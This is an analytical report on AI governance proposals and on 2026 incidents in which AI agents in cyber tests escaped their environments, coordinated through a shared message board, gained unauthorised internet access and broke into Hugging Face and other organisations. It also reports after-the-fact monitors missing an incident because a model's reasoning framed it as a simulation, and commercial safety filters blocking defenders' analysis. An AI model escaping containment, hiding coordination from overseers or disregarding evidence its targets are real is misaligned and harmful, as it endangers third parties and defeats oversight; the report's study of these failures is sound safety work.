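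Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Agreeing on a response in advance is supposed to settle those implications before the threshold is met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wasn't reading the securities filings could easily have missed the warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress across the industry. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time making them safer. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, but limiting the rate of progress would require cooperation from other companies and, in some cases, government support. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,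 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing less charitably, saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, the threshold measures progress towards one of the company's own goals, which makes it an awkward trigger for slowing down.

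Amodei has answered critics by pointing to decisions that cost Anthropic money, including a delay to Claude Mythos, very strict biology filters and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these costs were substantial. The decisions are evidence that the company sometimes acts cautiously, but it made them case by case, so others can rely on them much less than on a commitment.

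### Borrowing from bank regulation

A promise by one company also cannot deal with risks that build up across several. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors examined banks individually and missed how many had made similar bets. Basel III, the international rules that followed, requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and can require even more when lending grows unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for models that companies use internally, often before anyone outside sees them.

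Mehta starts with a government clearinghouse much like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would check them. The clearinghouse would pass each report to one of four working groups, on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would already have a playbook covering, for instance, when to cut a model off from a network. Staff from AI companies could join, but they could not judge their own employer's reports.

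The clearinghouse would also look for the same problem in several places. If the same trick defeated two companies' safeguards within one reporting period, the clearinghouse would raise a signal that neither company could have raised alone.

How tightly a company had to restrict a model would depend on three numbers. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

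compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the highest in the industry. Weighted red-team hours count how long experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults:

weighted hours = sum of (*h* × *ι* × *α*)

For each team, *h* is the hours worked, *ι* is its independence and *α* is its access to the model, from 0.2 for ordinary use to 1 for full access. The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or on unfamiliar tasks. Mehta does not specify how much each test should count towards this score.

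In the paper's example, about 400 researchers at a large AI company use a model as a research agent. Training the model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent's autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a system that feeds code into the company's products. Multiplying these three figures gives a best estimate of 3.15 × 10²⁵ for compute-at-risk. Mehta instead uses the top of both ranges, so that withholding information from regulators counts against a company. This gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

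The testing looks thorough until the weights are applied.

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own testers | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75, but the model has only 588 and 0.62. The company must therefore isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Independent testers must examine the model before anyone can reconsider its tier. Unlike most company frameworks, this approach ties a measurement to specific actions and sets conditions for ending them.

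### Can anyone measure these quantities?

A developer can measure only some of the inputs. It can calculate its computing power and count its testers' hours, but it has to judge autonomy, reach and the weights, and small changes to these matter a great deal. Here is the example again with different values.

| Autonomy | Reach | Compute-at-risk | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | No |
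| 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.83 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.38 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Mehta blames the strict result on the company's incomplete account of which tools the model can use. But even a full account that fixed autonomy at 0.70 would leave the model in the strictest tier, because the uncertainty about reach is enough to keep it there. Reach is probably the hardest of the three factors to estimate, since someone has to trace which products depend on code the agent has touched.

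The hours are also easy to inflate. The company is 412 weighted hours short, and it could fill the gap without any outside testers by adding about 1,370 hours from its own, or a month's work for nine people. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier testing. That would help, but a minimum number of fully independent hours would be simpler.

Like other safety tests, the robustness score can be misleading, because a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in real use. A high score could then loosen the controls on a model that still needs them.

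Mehta adds a capability surge index for responding to the industry as a whole. It mainly measures how fast compute-at-risk is growing across the most important developers, supplemented by results from dangerous-capability evaluations and scores on standard tasks for AI agents. If the industry's total compute-at-risk rose from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ in a quarter, the index would show growth of 50 per cent. Officials could choose whether to tighten the rules, but they would have to explain their decision in public.

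The scales for autonomy and reach are a problem because they are relative. The most autonomous system always scores 1, so if next year's best agent is twice as autonomous as this year's, it will get the same score and every older model's score will fall. The main part of the index would therefore mostly follow computing power. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so the index might not have shown that acceleration unless officials had accurately counted better training methods as extra compute. Fixed scales would solve this problem, though someone would need to extend them as models improved.

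Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in places. Capability has no balance sheet for auditors to check, and markets don't constantly reprice a developer's risk. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread. The numbers could therefore give false assurance, so Mehta proposes treating them as estimates to test in exercises, starting with a voluntary pilot. Basel's history supports some patience, since banks took advantage of being allowed to estimate their own risk, and regulators then had to limit how low those estimates could go.

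A government could also misuse the clearinghouse to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. Mehta would limit what companies report and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. Both safeguards seem worth having from the start, because a less scrupulous government could later inherit an office built for voluntary reports.

### Agreeing to act together

Collective agreements try to remove the excuse that a competitor will carry on. They differ mainly in what sets them off and who decides.

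| Arrangement | Trigger | Judge | Action | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | One developer's model fails dangerous-capability tests | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | All pause work on similar models | The model meets a safety threshold |
| Conditional treaty | A large training run, then an audit that finds unacceptable risk | National AI institutes | States make the developer pause | The institutes accept the evidence of safety |
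| Red line | A banned capability, use or amount of computing power | Whoever the agreement names | Prohibition | Never, or once adequate controls exist |
| Standing council | A worrying signal below any threshold | The council | A measure it must choose by a deadline | A fixed review date |

Under coordinated pausing, a developer whose model fails a test would stop training and releasing it, and other developers would be told to stop work on similar models and would hold back related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions: a voluntary one, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026, so a short pause by one company is possible, but it is much harder to get a company to stop because a rival's model failed a test.

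The most serious legal objection is that competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett reply that a shared auditor could test everyone's models and notify each company separately, so the companies wouldn't need to talk to each other. They consider this version especially promising, though they offer no full legal analysis. A shared auditor would also make it harder for a company that was behind to trigger a pause to catch up.

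They were less worried that China would catch up, partly because they thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That argument is weaker now that Chinese developers publish strong models for anyone to download. Their other reply, that a pause would be short, still helps answer the worry.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which training above a set amount of computing power would require audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. If national AI institutes judged the risk too high, governments would enforce a pause. Officials could check compliance by tracking chips, requiring cloud companies to report large customers and inspecting data centres.

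The immediate difficulty is political, because the treaty needs both the United States and China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, while China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back. Scholefield and colleagues expect support to grow as people see evidence of real harm, so they would begin with incident reporting, security audits and rules for cloud companies. That is sensible, but if governments join only after a disaster, the treaty will have failed to provide early warning of it.

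Evaluations are the weak point even if both countries sign, because neither a worrying result nor a reassuring one proves whether a model is safe. One option is to require developers to show that a model is safe instead of requiring officials to prove that it is dangerous. This gives developers a reason to produce better evidence, though it will delay some harmless models.

### Red lines and weak signals

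A red line leaves less room for argument. In 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. Some earlier proposals set the limit in computing power. Scholefield and colleagues review one that would ban any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model in Mehta's example would exceed that limit twelve times over, although it might be no more dangerous than models people use every day.

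Supporters can reply that the line should concern conduct instead, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission. That is closer to what people fear, but if officials learn of the copying only after it happens, they have no advance warning. A ban on conduct therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as a test showing that a model can copy itself, and an agreed response to that trigger.

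All of these agreements can fail when the evidence is just short of the trigger. A measured acceleration of 1.97 would not set off a rule written for 2, even though the true figure could easily be above 2. A standing council could deal with such cases if it were required to decide. Within ten days of a credible signal, for example, it might have to order more tests, impose a temporary restriction or publish its reasons for doing nothing.

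A council can be slow, unduly influenced by companies or alarmed by every odd result. It would also lack the main advantage of a fixed trigger, that nobody can dispute the need to respond once the trigger is met. A default could restore some of that advantage. If the council missed its deadline, the developer would have to repeat the test and limit access to the model until the results came in. Members could then no longer delay action by failing to agree on the danger.

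## What happened after the warnings of 2026?

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations while companies were testing the models, developers paused some of their most important work, and the US government intervened over AI models and encryption. Comparing these cases shows how long each warning took to reach people who could act, and how they responded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first signs came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May. It could not finish the task without internet access, so it tried to break out of its test environment. Other agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found they could leave each other notes in a software service they all used. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using these notes and reaching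 the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had seen it twice.

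Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The break-in began on a Saturday, and staff detected it early the following week with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. By then the company had informed the police, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They now advise other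 organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but only because agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, the companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

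OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current software for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The software wasn't running on these tests. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. People had also already seen the earlier signs. An alert that agents in a hacking test are hacking is easy to dismiss, but pausing one test for a few days would have been a much smaller loss than the weeks of disrupted research that followed. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of an escape would have justified the pause.

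The test also contained a warning sign. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had the most reason to look for a way to cheat when they could not solve their task, so a list of the unsolved tasks would have shown OpenAI which ones to monitor.

METR's investigation can't explain why the warnings of May and June stalled. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope left out how the company had investigated and what it planned to fix. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, and for narrower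 early findings to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Other companies look at their own tests

OpenAI's disclosure worked as a warning to its competitors. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified those organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

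This was very late for the victims. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly built the environment with a connection to the internet.

Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a set of test runs the review had missed, including a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents mainly as operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.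 Publishing early was still the right choice, since other developers could start checking their own tests while Anthropic corrected its explanation.

The January incident is probably the clearest missed warning of the year. All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built, and all involved accidental internet access. If someone had read the January record at the time, the two companies could have looked for the same mistake in their other tests before April.

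On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company during testing. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. A clearinghouse that had heard about the first incident could have alerted every developer using Irregular.

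Google's case became public in September, in The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so properly sealing the test environment would not have fully solved the problem.

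### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

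That framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune (2026), so the pause looks like a response agreed in advance. However, OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and the pause may have begun earlier. If the two weeks were over when the company announced the pause, it must have begun by 4 August. In that case, staff may have acted on early results, or the pause may have started because of Hugging Face, with the Astra finding later becoming a second reason for it.

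OpenAI also set time limits for future alerts. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the agents' work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both limits are met, the agents would have about an hour before staff stopped them, compared with the eight days between the start of the July attack and OpenAI's alert. An hour still isn't short for AI agents, since METR found that more than 50 of them had joined the message board and sent over 1,000 messages within a few hours of the first message.

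The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guaranteed developers would give themselves enough time in future. OpenAI paused again about a month later. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt system would have made little difference in June, when the on-call staff could have stopped the test but decided not to.

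### The PHP flaws

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. This gave defenders a head start in October, but a leak shortened it. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of the flaws spread before the fixes were released. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This was a sensible response to an uncertain warning, because a site can reopen once someone has installed the fix. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026)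 found no reports of mass exploitation. The precautions may have helped, or attackers may have been slower than people feared.

This case came closest to the disclosure process that O'Brien and colleagues want for dangerous AI capabilities. The people who found the danger knew whom to tell, and the people they told could remove it. The leak also shows why those who receive a warning need a temporary precaution ready in case the warning becomes public early.

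### Two actions by the US government

The first was the Commerce Department's June order, which kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. It shows that a government can withdraw a model quickly without a new law. But the administration keeps its testing framework secret, so outsiders have little basis for judging what danger the withdrawal prevented or what finding would lead to another.

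The second concerned encryption. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to the joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. They still urged industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly, because they expect criminals and hostile states to obtain similar AI.

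The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the statement doesn't name the affected systems or set deadlines. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details. Giving some companies more information than the public is reasonable, but a hospital's security staff would struggle to work out from the statement which systems to replace first.

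In separate, more practical guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist both ordinary and future quantum computers, and to isolate systems they couldn't fix immediately. It also described the AI discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but each on its own gave a different impression of the urgency.

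In June, President Trump had already signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move to new encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Two days before the statement, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a method quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though it said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems. Organisations would still be wise to install new encryption in a way that lets them replace it again.

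The warning came before any known attack of this kind, but the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Better encryption will protect future medical records, but not copies that have already been stolen.

### How long everything took

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI staff see an agent on the message board and the internet, about 26 May | Break-in begins, 11 July | About 6½ weeks |
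| | Alert about agents probing the network, 27 June | Break-in begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 1 day |
| | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | California sues, 16 November | 118 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest incident, April | Anthropic finds all three, 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
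| | Anthropic finds all three, 24 July | It notifies the organisations, 27 July | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Incident, January | Anthropic finds it, August | 6 to 8 months |
| Meta | Anthropic discloses the problem at Irregular, 30 July | Meta confirms its own case, 5 August | 6 days |
| Astra | OpenAI's finding, 7 August | OpenAI tells the public, 18 August | 11 days |
| OpenAI's second pause | Pause begins, 20 September | Pause ends, 1 October | 11 days |
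| PHP | Emergency fixes, 21 October | Successful attacks on decoys, by 26 October | 5 days at most |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Commerce Department acts, 12 June | Models return, 1 July | 19 days |
| Encryption | Anthropic announces a finding, 30 November | Agencies' joint statement, 2 December | 2 days |

Most of the long delays came before the right people understood what had happened. Once they did, they usually told the victims within days. Faster reporting deadlines would have changed little in the Anthropic cases, because the company couldn't report break-ins that nobody had found. Reading the test records sooner would have uncovered them months earlier.

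The incidents also differed in when people noticed a problem. At OpenAI, in the PHP case and probably in the encryption case, someone saw a sign of danger before serious harm. Anthropic learned of its incidents only afterwards, and nothing in Meta's public statements suggests it had earlier warning.

### Who followed a plan, and who told other governments?

Existing plans worked best where the danger resembled an old one. PHP's developers already had a process for handling reported flaws, and the encryption warning sped up a change already under way. OpenAI had a safety framework and an incident response plan, but it says its staff should have responded sooner to some early signs. It has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it. Anthropic quickly decided to halt its evaluations, but it did so after another company's announcement, not after an alarm of its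 own.

There is no public sign that any government formally warned another about these cases. Companies told other companies, Hugging Face told the police, and the British institute published an account of its incident. Officials may have exchanged private messages, especially about encryption. But a government outside those conversations would have learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's website, as the public did.

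American officials mostly responded afterwards. In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. On 24 September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations of AI incidents, with direct access to companies' records and findings made public.

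California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's unfair competition law. No court has tested these allegations yet. If California wins, developers will have to pay for more of the harm their tests cause to others, which would give them a stronger financial reason to stop a doubtful test.

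### Which changes lasted?

The pauses were temporary, but some of the safeguards companies introduced during them are still in place. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so the company will always have a competitive reason to monitor less.

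Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company has also asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and that the tasks can be solved. It has resumed its cyber evaluations under these rules, both internally and with partners.

Some of the new monitoring has a serious weakness. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify everything as a simulation. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A company that relied only on reading models' explanations could miss a similar incident.

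### Warnings that worked, or no system at all?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and there is a good case that people heeded it. The known damage was limited, OpenAI published a detailed account, and within about two weeks Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases. Developers made real sacrifices to make their tests safer. On this view, the industry learned from a moderate accident before a model could cause a disaster, and that is about as much as anyone could expect with a new technology.

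The opposite reading starts with the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's staff saw the danger in May and June, but the company had no reliable way to tell the people who could stop the tests. Its July alert came from a separate attack on its own network. Anthropic searched its records because of an announcement that OpenAI made after its agents happened to attack a company with unusually good defences. If the agents had attacked a small hospital instead, it might have noticed nothing, like the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

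The second reading fits the evidence better before 21 July, and the first fits better afterwards. Companies responded quickly to a public embarrassment, but that is a poor substitute for a warning system because someone has to be harmed first. The September pause is harder to classify. A research model had again gained internet access it should not have had, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its controls. This time, the company halted its most advanced work for 11 days. Whether the incident counts as an early warning depends on what the model could have done next and how soon OpenAI noticed.
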